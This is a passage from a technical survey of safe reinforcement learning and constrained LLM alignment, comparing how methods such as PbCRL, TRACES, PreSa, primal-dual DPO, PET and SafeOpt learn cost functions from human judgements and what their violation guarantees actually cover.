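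*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* shows the same failure in simulated robot navigation. It compares a version of Safe RLHF's cost learning with its own method, PbCRL, which trains the learned cost of unsafe trajectories to exceed a margin δ instead of just zero. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Task and true budget | Cost learning | Learned cost (limit 0) | True cost | Cost model's accuracy |
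|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | Safe RLHF style | 0.12 | 27.0 | 85% |
| Goal, 20 | PbCRL | 0.50 | 18.5 | 87% |
| Push, 35 | Safe RLHF style | 1.62 | 41.9 | 84% |
| Push, 35 | PbCRL | −0.73 | 34.9 | 86% |
| Button, 40 | Safe RLHF style | −0.51 | 50.8 | 82% |
| Button, 40 | PbCRL | −0.12 | 37.5 | 80% |

On Button, the more accurate cost model produced the policy that exceeded the cost budget. The paper attributes the violations to the learned costs being distributed roughly symmetrically, while the true costs have a long tail of very bad episodes.

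PbCRL's margin raises the costs in that tail, but the accompanying theorem shows only that they are higher than without the margin, not that they are high enough. On Goal, the true cost fell from 28.1 with no margin to 18.5 with δ = 1 and 16.5 with δ = 2, so the result depends on choosing δ well. PbCRL adjusts δ during training until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the labelled share. Matching the shares can't guarantee the right average cost, since both are already 10% in the example with one episode costing 200.

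The same experiments measured what happens when the policy moves away from the labelled data. With a cost model trained only on trajectories collected beforehand, the true cost was 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, both over budget. Adding labels on the current policy's trajectories during training lowered the true cost to 18.5 and 34.9.

### Labels on whole episodes

Labelling every action takes a lot of work, so some methods use one label per episode. This creates a credit-assignment problem, since an "unsafe" label on a 500-step episode doesn't identify the harmful step.

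Chirra and colleagues begin with the natural likelihood, where p(s, a) is the estimated probability that a state-action pair is safe. A stretch of behaviour is safe only if every step is, so its probability of being safe is the product of the p's. An unsafe stretch contributes −log(1 − Π p) to the loss. This loss is numerically unusable for long stretches. If an untrained model gives every step a probability of 0.5, the product over 500 steps is about 10⁻¹⁵¹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Their surrogate loss replaces 1 − Π p with Π(1 − p), whose logarithm is a sum over steps. This is the same as giving every step the label of its stretch. The surrogate is an upper bound on the original loss, because the probability that at least one step is unsafe is never less than the probability that all of them are.

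Let d_g(s, a) and d_b(s, a) be how often a pair appears in stretches labelled safe and unsafe. The surrogate loss is lowest at

p(s, a) = d_g / (d_g + d_b),

and the inferred cost is 1 when p is below one half, which means that d_b exceeds d_g. Their guarantee that any policy within budget on this inferred cost is truly within budget relies on an evaluator who never overlooks an unsafe step, so that d_g = 0 for unsafe pairs.

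The argument needs only the weaker condition that every unsafe pair the policy visits appears in the feedback, and appears more often in stretches labelled unsafe than in stretches labelled safe. An evaluator who overlooks 30% of unsafe stretches at random still satisfies this condition, given enough data, but one who overlooks 60% of the stretches with harmful calendar invitations may not, and the inferred cost of those invitations can then be 0. The guarantee also requires a perfectly fitted cost model and a correct measurement of the policy's expected inferred cost.

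The guarantee comes with false alarms on harmless actions. Suppose every office task begins with opening the mailbox, and 60% of tasks early in training involve some harm. Opening the mailbox then appears mostly in unsafe tasks, so the inferred cost flags it in every task, and no policy can meet a 5% limit. Chirra and colleagues ran into this problem in a driving simulator, where an untrained policy was so unsafe that nearly every long stretch would have been labelled unsafe. They labelled single steps instead, as they did in tasks with small obstacles.

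In seven simpler tasks, which limited a robot's position or speed, a script with access to the true cost supplied all the labels. Each label covered a whole episode of 500 or 1,000 steps, and each task used between about 650 and 4,200 episodes. In one task, a robot circling inside a safe area violated the limit on 1.9% of steps, compared with 0.4% for the best run with known costs.

False alarms also tend to persist. Chirra and colleagues suggest that a policy avoids regions with overestimated costs, so it never collects the feedback that would correct them. They suggest that underestimates do get corrected because the policy visits those regions, but this happens only if the evaluator recognises the harm. When *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* tested their method on Goal, the policy had a true cost of 8.2 against a budget of 20, but its learned cost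 was 89.5. It earned only about a quarter of the reward available with known costs.

### When the budget is unknown too

Chirra and colleagues assume that the designer knows the budget. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, assume that both the cost and the budget are unknown, and that each label records only whether the episode's total cost stayed within the budget. A simple model of such labels is

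P(episode is safe) = σ(d̂ − Σ ĉ(s_t, a_t)),

where d̂ is an estimated budget. Adding a constant k to both d̂ and the episode's total cost leaves this probability unchanged. If the constraint used the same undiscounted total, the shift would be harmless, because only the difference matters. But the training constraint discounts costs. Spread k = 10 evenly over 1,000 steps, with γ = 0.99. The budget rises by 10 and the discounted cost by only about 1, so the constraint becomes looser by 9 although the model fits the labels exactly as well.

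Low and Kumar therefore propose a second model, which estimates the probability that an episode has been safe so far. Each step multiplies that probability by a factor between 0 and 1, and the step's cost is minus the logarithm of the factor. A harmless step has a factor of 1 and so a cost of 0, which fixes the zero point of the cost scale. The policy must keep the average total cost per episode below −log 0.9, or about 0.105, which implies by Jensen's inequality that the average probability of a safe episode is at least 90%. The condition is conservative because an episode with a 1% probability of being safe has a total cost of 4.6, so the average reaches the limit if 2.3% of episodes are like this, even if the rest have zero cost.

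The guarantee applies to the share of episodes that stay within the hidden budget, not to the average cost, and it requires accurate probabilities for the policy's own episodes. Discounting also weakens the guarantee. With γ = 0.99, a fall in the safety probability at step 200 counts for only 13% of its size, so a policy can satisfy the discounted constraint without meeting the 90% standard. This matters because the learned cost typically peaks when the accumulated true cost crosses the budget, which may happen late in an episode.

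In simulation, with scripted labels and a true budget of 25, policies trained with the second model had average costs within the budget on all 12 tasks. Policies trained with the simple model exceeded it on several. On a hopping robot, the average cost was 284 with the simple model and 17 with the second. Low and Kumar first trained the models to about 95% accuracy on existing data, then kept retraining them on newly labelled episodes as the policy changed.

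### Learning from demonstrations

Demonstrations require no labels, but they are more ambiguous evidence about cost. A demonstrator may avoid an action because it is forbidden or because it earns little reward. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer the constraint from demonstrations, usually assuming the reward is known.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies how to infer the reward when the constraints are known, but one of its results also limits what can be learned about the cost. If the Slater condition holds and the objective includes a term that makes the best policy unique, solving the constrained problem is equivalent to maximising r − λ\*c without a constraint, where λ\* is the optimal Lagrange multiplier. Behaviour therefore depends on the cost only through λ\*c, so even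 with a known reward, demonstrations can't distinguish a cost from one twice as large with half the multiplier. If the constraint isn't binding, λ\* is 0 and the behaviour contains no information about the cost.

A penalty inferred this way may also fail for a new task. One task in five offers the harmful shortcut, which earns 1. If demonstrators choose slightly at random, with log-odds of taking the shortcut equal to five times its reward minus the penalty, those who just meet the 5% harm budget take it 25% of the time it is offered. The inferred penalty is then 1.22, since 5 × (1 − 1.22) is the logarithm of 1/3. If the shortcut earns 2 in a new task, an agent with the same penalty takes it 98% of the time and does harm in almost 20% of tasks. A constraint would have raised the penalty to keep harm within the 5% budget.

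Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, avoid inferring a penalty. They assume that the cost is linear in known features of states and actions, with unknown weights, so a policy's expected cost is the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals. If demonstrated policies π₁, …, π_k are all safe, then a policy whose feature totals are a mixture of theirs, with non-negative weights w_i that sum to one, has cost

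J_c(π) = Σ w_i J_c(π_i) ≤ Σ w_i d = d.

The designer does not need to know the cost or the budget, because the inequality holds for every cost that is linear in the features. Lindner and colleagues then search for the mixture that earns the most reward on the new task. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe. In a finite task, the features can be the occupancy measure itself. Every cost is then linear in the features, but the agent is restricted to mixtures of behaviour that people have already shown. When the designer estimates the feature totals from sampled trajectories, the guarantee allows a small violation that shrinks with more samples.

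Both approaches depend on the demonstrations being safe. Suppose one demonstrator in ten always takes the shortcut and the others take it 25% of the time. The average rate is 32.5%, and the penalty method infers a penalty of 1.15, which reproduces a harm rate of 6.5% on the original task. The mixture method can do much worse because the shortcut earns extra reward, so the search puts all the weight on the flawed demonstrator and the agent does harm in 20% of tasks. Adding more safe demonstrations doesn't help, because the search can still give them no weight.

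A cap on the weights would limit the damage. If flawed demonstrations can receive at most a fraction w of the total weight, and each exceeds the budget by at most v, the violation is at most wv. Here v is 15 percentage points, so capping each of the ten demonstrators at 20% of the weight limits the violation to 3 points. The cap also prevents the agent from relying on the best safe demonstrator.

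### Random errors in the labels

Random labelling mistakes can make a policy that exceeds its cost limit appear to meet it. Suppose reviewers flip 30% of labels, whatever the true label. For an answer with cost c, the probability of an "unsafe" label changes from σ(c) to 0.3 + 0.4σ(c). An answer at the threshold still gets that label half the time, so the threshold stays at zero, but the fitted costs shrink towards zero, and high costs shrink most. A cost of 5 becomes 0.83, while a cost of −1 becomes −0.37. If 20% of a policy's answers have a cost of 5 and the rest a cost of −1, its true average is 0.2, which is over the limit. With the noisy labels, its fitted average is −0.13, which is under the limit. More labels don't correct this unless the designer knows the flip rate and includes it in the model.

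*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* measured how noise distorts the learned costs by comparing their distribution with that of the true costs. The Wasserstein distance in the table measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so lower is better.

| Noisy preference labels | PbCRL, Goal | Safe RLHF style, Goal | PbCRL, driving | Safe RLHF style, driving |
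|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

On Goal, PbCRL's advantage disappears at 30% noise. Noise does much less damage in driving, where the two methods are nearly equal throughout. These distances don't show whether the policies exceeded their budgets.

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) measured true costs with noisy safety labels in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*. Their method, PreSa, trains the policy directly on preferences about reward and on safe or unsafe labels, without a separate cost model. It scores a stretch of behaviour by how much more likely it is under the new policy than under a reference policy, and requires these scores to predict the safety labels well on average. The table shows true cost when they flipped safety labels,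 scaled so that the budget is 1.

| Flipped safety labels | BallRun | BallCircle | DroneRun | DroneCircle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 1.49 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 1.41 |

PreSa met all four budgets at 10% label noise but only two at 30%. A version of Safe RLHF exceeded three of the four budgets even with clean labels. When 30% of the reward preferences were flipped instead, PreSa stayed within every budget, but its reward on DroneCircle fell from 0.54 to 0.18.

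PreSa's constraint contains no expected cost, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that a policy stays within a cost budget. Gong and colleagues prove that the average safety score on the dataset is close to the average over the distribution that produced the data. Their theorem doesn't cover the different distribution that the new policy generates, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that a policy that meets the constraint will remain safe in use.

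### Errors that every judge shares

Designers often check labels by measuring how well reviewers agree, but agreement can't reveal an error that all of them make. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of harmful tasks. If the misses are independent, two reviewers disagree on 18% of harmful tasks, and a majority of three misses only 2.8%. If every reviewer misses the same 10%, perhaps because none of them knows that a certain file is confidential, a majority of any size still misses 10%, even though the reviewers never disagree on harmful tasks.

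If every judge responds to c\* + h, where c\* is the true cost and h is a shared error, their labels and comparisons have the same distribution as those from unbiased judges in a world where the true cost is c\* + h. Adding more judges with the same error therefore can't reveal h, and neither can replacing them with classifiers trained on their labels.

Most of the experiments above can't test for shared error because a script generated their labels from the true cost. Gong and colleagues also ran a small study in which people labelled simulated driving and later judged the trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. The participants rated 85% of PreSa's behaviour safe, compared with 63% for the version of Safe RLHF. Hiding the method prevents favouritism, but a hazard that people tend to overlook on screen would be missing from both the training labels and the final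 ratings.

To detect a shared error, the firm needs evidence that doesn't depend on the same judgement. It could compare labels with later outcomes, such as complaints from clients whose files went to the wrong person, or insert tasks with known harmful actions and count how many the reviewers miss. Inserted tasks measure the miss rate only for kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of.

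## Violation bounds for policies trained on a fixed set of judgements

A firm may have to train its policy on a fixed set of judgements because collecting more is difficult. Two recent theorems bound how far such a policy can exceed its budget under the true cost. Both concern language models that give a single answer to each prompt, so errors don't accumulate over many steps and the bounds have no 1/(1 − γ) factor.

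### From comparisons to a violation bound

Latham and Moharrami fit a reward and a cost to N comparisons between pairs of answers. (Their minimum level of welfare is the same as a budget on minus the welfare.) They make four main assumptions:

- The reference policy, which produced the answers, gives every possible answer a positive probability.
- The true reward and cost are weighted sums of n known features φ(x, a) of the prompt and answer. The feature vector has length at most 1 and the vector of weights has length at most B, so every score lies between −B and B.
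- The compared answers differ in every combination of features, so no change in the weights leaves all the comparison probabilities the same.
- Some policy meets the budget with slack.

They choose the weights that make the recorded comparisons most likely. Let V be the average of ΔΔᵀ over the compared pairs, where Δ is the difference between the two answers' feature vectors. In the version of the bound with explicit constants, the fitted cost of every answer is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

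ε = (1/v) √(2(n ln 5 + ln(12/δ)) / N) × max √(φᵀV⁻¹φ)

of its true cost. The maximum is over all prompts and answers, and v is defined below.

The last factor measures coverage and is large if some answer has a combination of features that hardly varied among the compared pairs. An answer absent from the archive can still be well covered if its features varied in other answers. This is the main benefit of assuming a linear cost, since the coverage coefficient C_π is infinite for a policy that gives answers absent from the data.

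The factor v is the logistic curvature,

v = 1 / (2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)),

which measures how informative a comparison is when two scores differ by the maximum, 2B. With scores bounded by 3, v is 1/(2 + e⁶ + e⁻⁶), or about 1/405. Reviewers then agree on the worse answer 99.75% of the time when the costs differ by 6, and 99.3% of the time when they differ by 5, so it takes a great many comparisons to tell the two cases apart. Since ε is proportional to 1/v, the number of comparisons needed grows like 1/v².

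Suppose there are 50 features and the firm wants ε = 0.1 with 95% confidence. Even with ideal coverage, the last factor is about 5. The formula then requires about 39 million comparisons if B = 1 and 71 billion if B = 3. The proof assumes every comparison is as uninformative as possible, so far fewer may be enough in a real archive, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

This ε is a uniform error bound like the earlier one, except that the theorem derives it from the data. It limits the violation of every policy at once, so the firm can use the same archive both to fit the cost and to choose the policy.

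Latham and Moharrami also penalise the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, with weight η. For a given multiplier λ, the best policy then has a closed form, which multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp((r̂ − λĉ)/η) and rescales. Only λ remains to be found. Their algorithm starts at λ = 0, takes T steps, and returns a single policy whose true violation is at most

ε + LR/(T + 1),

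where R is an upper limit on λ and L is at most B²/η. With B = 3, η = 0.3 and R = 10, the second term falls to 0.1 after 3,000 steps. More steps reduce it further, but only more or better data reduce ε.

Errors in the reward matter less than errors in the cost. The bound on lost reward is ε_r²/(2η) + Rε, where ε_r is the error in the reward and ε is the error in the cost. If both errors are 0.1, the first term is 0.017 and the second is 1.

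### Certified feasibility, or a refusal

A conservative variant lowers the budget by ε. It repeatedly halves an interval that contains the right λ and returns the upper end, where the measured cost is within the lowered budget. The true cost is then within the original budget with probability at least 1 − δ. Twenty halvings reduce the remaining optimisation error to 0.003 in the example. However, lowering the budget doubles the term Rε in the bound on lost reward.

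Before the search, the algorithm checks whether the policy that always chooses the answer with the lowest ĉ has a measured cost strictly below the lower budget. If it doesn't, no policy does, and the algorithm stops and reports that it couldn't certify a policy. A true slack of more than 2ε guarantees that this won't happen. With less slack, the algorithm may stop even though a safe policy exists.

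Latham and Moharrami say the constraint concerns an average over a fixed distribution of prompts and is "not a per-prompt, per-response, or distribution-shift guarantee". If 90% of an office agent's requests have an expected cost of −1 and the rest, all about confidential files, have an expected cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which is within a budget of 0. If confidential requests rise to 15%, the same policy's average cost becomes 0.35, which exceeds the budget. They also warn that if the true cost isn't linear in the features, the error "need not vanish with more preference data". The algorithm needs exact averages over all answers, which is feasible for a short list of candidates but not for free text.

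Their experiment with real judgements is far from the theorem's conditions. It uses about 74,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safety judgements. The policy chooses between two given answers to each prompt, maximising safety subject to a minimum level of helpfulness. The shortfall in helpfulness fell from 0.24 to 0.0006 on the training data and to zero on the test data, but it was measured with learned scores, so these results don't establish whether the true constraint holds.

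The fitted weights had a length of about 116. With B = 116, 1/v is about 10¹⁰¹, and ε takes its trivial maximum of 2B = 232, which is nearly a thousand times the shortfall that training removed. The experiment also used a step-size rule that the theorem does not cover. In simulations where the true cost was known and linear, the true violation approached zero as the number of comparisons rose to 3,000.

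### Primal-dual DPO, term by term

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, avoid the linear assumption. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO works because the best KL-regularised policy determines the reward it maximises, up to a constant for each prompt. Du and colleagues first train a model on comparisons of helpfulness, then use it to supply the reward when training a second model on comparisons of harm, so they don't need a separate cost model.

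Without a cost model, the algorithm needs another way to decide whether the policy is over budget. In each of K rounds, it does the following:

1. It trains a policy on the archived comparisons with the current λ.
2. It samples N new answers from this policy and asks people M times whether each answer is safe.
3. It converts the share of "unsafe" labels for each answer into log-odds, which estimate the answer's cost, and averages them.
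4. It adds a multiple of this average to λ, keeping λ between 0 and 2ρ.

Here ρ is a known upper bound on the optimal Lagrange multiplier. Such a bound exists if some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget. The output is a mixture of the K policies. With high probability, its true expected cost exceeds the budget by at most a constant times the sum of five terms. In the table, C is the largest possible absolute value of the cost.

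| Source of error | How the term behaves |
|---|---|
| The primal-dual loop | Shrinks like C/√K |
| Estimating the policy's cost from N answers | Shrinks like C/√N |
| Estimating each answer's cost from M labels | Shrinks like W/√M, where W is about 2 + e^C + e^(−C) |
| Coverage of the harm comparisons | Depends on answers given by the best policy and by all K trained policies |
| Coverage of the helpfulness comparisons, divided by ρ | Depends on the same answers |

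Each answer needs many labels to make the third term small. An answer with a cost of −3 gets a "safe" label 95% of the time. With ten labels, there is a 61% chance that all are "safe", which makes the estimated log-odds minus infinity. With C = 3, a million possible prompt–answer pairs, 100 rounds and 100 answers per round, reducing the third term to 0.1 takes about 1.6 million labels per answer.

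The coverage terms are even more demanding because the analysis gives each prompt–answer pair its own feature. These features can represent any bounded cost function, so realizability holds if people's judgements follow the Bradley–Terry model. But comparing two answers no longer gives information about similar ones, and the bound grows with the square root of the number of pairs. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10⁴⁵⁰ answers of 100 tokens, so the theorem gives no useful bound for free text.

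Du and colleagues state that the bound approaches zero with enough data and good coverage, but the coverage terms as written do not. Comparisons leave the zero point of each prompt's costs undetermined, and a larger dataset doesn't remove this uncertainty from the terms. The problem looks repairable, because the unknown offset cancels when the proof subtracts the trained policy's cost error from the best policy's, since both policies answer the same prompts. The bound loses this cancellation by limiting the two errors separately.

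### What the implementation changes

Because human labels are expensive, Du and colleagues never ran the algorithm their theorem describes. One implementation fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. Nothing raises λ when the policy causes too much harm, so this implementation penalises harm without imposing a budget, and the violation bound doesn't apply.

The other implementation keeps adjusting λ but replaces the fresh labels with an existing cost model, beaver-7b-unified-cost from the Safe RLHF project. The guarantee then applies to the cost this model predicts. If the model understates the policies' average costs by up to b, carrying this error through the proof adds up to 2b to the violation bound, and more rounds or answers don't reduce this addition. Fresh labels matter because they measure each new policy on its own answers, which the cost model's training data may not include.

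A threshold on one learned cost gave little control over another when Du and colleagues trained policies with several thresholds on the first cost model and scored them with a second one from the same project. Raising the training threshold from 1.4 to 1.6 raised the average cost on the second model from −2.5 to 5.6. At their chosen threshold of 1.495 the average was 3.0, and at 1.5 it was 4.5. The two models may use different scales, and training lasted only 20 steps, so the policies may not have met their thresholds even on the first model.

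The paper's tables also conflict with its conclusion that adjusting λ greatly improves results. With λ fixed at 3, the average cost was −10.6 and the reward was 0.14. The adjusted version did worse on both measures at its chosen threshold, with a cost of 3.0 and a reward of −10.0.

### Replacing coverage with exploration

Du and colleagues also propose an online version that collects new comparisons in every round. It adds a bonus to the reward of poorly covered answers and subtracts a bonus from their cost, so the policy gives more of them. People then compare these answers with answers from a fixed baseline policy, which adds comparisons to the archive where it had few.

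This approach treats an answer whose harm nobody has judged as less harmful than the current estimate, whereas a pessimistic cost estimate would treat it as more harmful. People then find out how harmful the answer is by reading it. Paid reviewers bear that risk if they read the answers in a closed setting, and ordinary users bear it if the comparisons come from them. If an office agent acts before anyone judges the result, the clients whose files it sends would bear the risk. The theorem limits the average cost of the final mixture, but unlike the guarantees for algorithms with a known safe baseline, it doesn't ensure that each exploring policy stays within budget.

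The formula also requires a very large amount of exploration, about 8 million comparisons per round with 100 rounds, a million prompt–answer pairs and a regularisation setting of 1. And 100 rounds would be far too few, because the exploration term shrinks only like the square root of a million divided by the number of rounds.

Another problem with the online theorem, as written, is that no policy can satisfy its assumption about the baseline policy. For any change in cost, comparisons with the baseline must provide at least a fixed fraction of the information that direct measurements of the baseline's answers would provide. But comparisons provide no information about a change that raises the cost of every answer to a prompt equally, so the fraction must be zero, and the bound divides by it. Measuring all costs relative to the baseline might avoid the problem.

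### Covering only the best policy

The theorem for primal-dual DPO requires the data to cover every policy produced during training. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025) explain in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* that such requirements are common because a primal-dual method has to estimate the current policy's cost to update λ, and a fixed dataset may contain little data on the situations that policy visits. A bad estimate then moves λ in the wrong direction.

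Their algorithm, PDOCRL, searches for weights on the recorded state-action pairs that make the weighted data resemble the behaviour of the best policy, instead of evaluating each policy separately. The data need to cover only that policy, meaning that the ratio μ_π/μ_D of its state-action distribution to that of the data is at most C\*. The violation is then of order C\*/√n for n recorded transitions, ignoring logarithms and the effects of slack and discounting.

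In exchange, PDOCRL needs a strong form of realizability. The function class must contain the value functions of every policy the algorithm could choose, not just the best one. Ko and colleagues construct a case where the class contains everything needed to describe the best policy, but a worse policy also solves the equations.

The theorem treats the cost signals as given. If they come from a classifier, the theorem bounds the violation measured with the learned cost ĉ. By the transfer identity, the violation under the true cost also depends on the classifier's average error under the policy that PDOCRL returns. The theorem doesn't show that the data cover this policy, so a classifier that is accurate on the data may still misjudge the policy's behavior. Partial coverage is therefore enough for planning with a known cost, but not for learning the cost from the same data.

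PDOCRL's average cost was within budget on all eight simulated control tasks with known costs. On two of them, the average was about 85% of the budget and the standard deviation was at least 80% of the budget, so some individual results must have exceeded the budget.

### Pessimistic models of human judgement

A pessimistic cost model can protect the constraint when coverage is poor. The firm chooses a policy that stays within budget under every cost function in the model class that fits the judgements about as well as the best one. Poor coverage enlarges this set of cost functions and rules out more policies, so the firm gives up reward rather than violating the constraint. As with the uncertainty sets described earlier, the guarantee holds only if the set contains c\*, so it depends on realizability.

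*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical approximation for rewards, called PET. PET repeatedly samples several answers, picks the one the reward model scores highest, and trains the model to score it lower relative to a reference answer while still fitting the comparisons. If the class of reward models contains the true reward, the resulting policy does nearly as well on the true reward as any policy of the same kind that the data cover. The theorem has no cost constraint, and its error includes a factor (1 + e^R)², which grows exponentially with the reward bound R and is about 445 when R = 3. The bound of Latham and Moharrami has the same exponential weakness.

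They tested PET on summarising online posts, with a larger language model judging how often each summary beat one written by a person.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, optimising the ordinary reward model ruined the summaries, but optimising the pessimistic model did not. The pessimistic model's best result was barely above that of an ordinary model with the penalty. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that a policy can move far from its training data and remain good. That is encouraging for pessimistic cost models, but a win rate is an average, so it doesn't rule out the rare, serious errors that a cost budget is meant to limit.

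### Guarantees for the last policy

Du and colleagues, like Ko and colleagues, prove guarantees for a mixture of policies, but a company normally deploys the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses a simple two-player problem to show how the last policy can diverge. One player maximises xy over x while the other minimises it over y, and both take gradient steps of size α. Each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), so with α = 0.1 they are 145 times as far away after 1,000 steps, even though the average of their positions can converge.

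Li and colleagues damp this oscillation with two updates per round. The algorithm first predicts the next policy and multiplier, then uses the predictions to make the actual update. They prove that the last policy converges to the optimum if the policy can be any probability distribution over answers. If the policy is a neural network, it converges only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on estimation error and on what the network can represent.

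Their constraint uses fixed reward models fitted to human comparisons, so the policy converges to the optimum for the learned cost. The theorem needs no realizability assumption about the true cost because the true cost doesn't appear in the constraint. Latham and Moharrami also prove a guarantee for the last policy, and theirs holds for the true cost, but they have only one constraint and compute the best policy exactly for each value of the multiplier λ. The multiplier then rises steadily towards its solution without overshooting, but this argument fails with several constraints.

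| Theorem | Realizability | Cost or reward in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Latham and Moharrami | Assumed: reward and cost are linear in known features | True cost |
| Du and colleagues, with fresh labels | Automatic, because each prompt–answer pair has its own feature | True cost, if labels follow the assumed model |
| Ko and colleagues | Assumed: value functions of all policies and the best policy's data weights | The cost given to the algorithm |
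| Xu and colleagues | Assumed: the class contains the true reward | True reward, with no cost constraint |
| Li and colleagues | Not assumed for the true cost | Learned cost |

### Which assumptions the data can test

Coverage is the easiest assumption to check in a linear model. The firm can compute V from its archive and look at V's smallest eigenvalue. A value near zero means some combination of features hardly varied among the compared answers. After training, the firm can replace φ in the formula for ε with the final policy's average feature vector. This gives an error bound for that policy alone, which is never larger than ε. Coverage of the best policy, which Ko and colleagues assume, is harder to check because nobody knows which policy is best.

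Latham and Moharrami also give a test for slack. For example, if the policy that always picks the answer with the lowest ĉ has a measured cost 0.5 below the budget, and its error bound is 0.2, then some policy has a true slack of at least 0.3. Like the error bound, this test is valid only if the true cost is linear.

Data can refute linearity but not prove it. The firm can fit the model on part of the archive and check whether its predicted probabilities match the judgements in the rest. If adding features clearly improves the predictions, the original features were inadequate. A good match supports the model only for the kinds of answer in the archive.

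The Bradley–Terry model can be tested more specifically, because its log-odds must add up. If reviewers judge answer X worse than Y 73% of the time, and Y worse than Z 73% of the time, they should judge X worse than Z 88% of the time. Repeated judgements of such triples can show that the model is wrong. The limit B is harder to verify, because very large differences in cost all produce nearly unanimous judgements. If the norm of the fitted weights reaches B, then B is probably too small, and raising it weakens the guarantee exponentially.

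The firm can check whether the prompts have changed by training a classifier to distinguish archived prompts from current ones. If the classifier does much better than chance, the theorem no longer bounds the average over current prompts. The classifier doesn't measure whether the new prompts lead to more harm, and it may miss a new type of request that is rare.

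## Guarantees at every step from safe exploration and shields

A limit on average cost can still allow some unsafe actions. A firm may accept harm in 5% of office tasks, but a robot could be destroyed the first time it drives off a ledge. For cases like the robot's, researchers have developed two kinds of method meant to prevent every unsafe trial or action. Safe exploration tries only options that earlier readings indicate are safe. A shield blocks actions that could lead to a state the designer has declared unsafe.

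### How SafeOpt enlarges a safe set

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tunes the settings of a system such as a robot controller or a brain-stimulation device. Each trial runs the system with one setting x and returns a noisy reading of a safety function f(x), which must not fall below a threshold h. If safety is expressed as a cost, f is the negative of that cost. In the original version f also measures performance, while later versions allow separate safety functions. The designer must supply at least one safe setting to start from.

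The algorithm models f with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for every setting. Both depend on a kernel k(x, x′), a number that expresses how closely the model expects f(x) and f(x′) to be related. A reading at one setting therefore carries information about similar settings. In each round, SafeOpt does the following:

1. It computes an interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) for every setting.
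2. It adds a setting x′ to the safe set if ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x already in the set. Here ℓ(x) is the lower end of the interval at x, d is distance, and L is a known limit on how fast f changes.
3. Within the safe set, it finds the settings that might be the best and those whose readings might enlarge the set.
4. It tries the most uncertain of these settings and updates the model.

If the intervals contain f at every setting and in every round, no trial is unsafe. The theorem says that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that β is large enough. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a value that software can calculate from the data. In the usual case it is

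β_t = B + (R/s) √( ln det(I + K_t/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ) ),

where R limits the size of the noise, s² is the noise variance that the model assumes, and K_t is the table of kernel values between the settings tried so far. The noise must average to zero, so the theorem doesn't cover bias in the readings. The remaining term, B, is an upper bound on the norm of f in the space of functions that the kernel generates. With no noise, β is simply B.

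### What the norm measures

The norm describes how sharply a function varies compared with what the kernel leads the model to expect. It satisfies

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ √( k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′) ).

Suppose that k(x, x) is 1 for every setting, and that f rises by 1 between two settings with a kernel value of 0.99. The square root is then about 0.14, so the norm must be at least 7.1. If the kernel value is 0.9999 instead, the norm must be at least 71.

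These are lower limits, whereas SafeOpt requires an upper limit. More readings can reveal a sharp change and so raise the lower limit, but they can't rule out a sharper change between the tested settings.

If the kernel is continuous, a function that jumps abruptly has no finite norm. Harm labels can jump this way, because changing one letter of an address can turn a harmless email into a leak. But the share of tasks that result in harm may vary smoothly with a setting, such as how often the office agent asks for confirmation. The assumption is therefore more plausible for tuning a system's settings than for judging its individual actions.

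### Violations from a wrong norm bound

Fiedler and colleagues found no known mathematical description of the norm that converts realistic knowledge about a system into a numerical upper bound. Their later summary, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), says that established engineering knowledge cannot currently provide a reliable bound. As far as they know, every earlier implementation had replaced the theoretical β with a constant, such as 2, 3 or 4, which means the theorem no longer applies.

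To measure the effect, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each function. They set δ = 0.01, so under the theorem, at most 1% of runs on any function would include an unsafe trial. In the table, a final performance of 0% means the safety threshold and 100% means the function's best value.

| Algorithm | Runs that did not start exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
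|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
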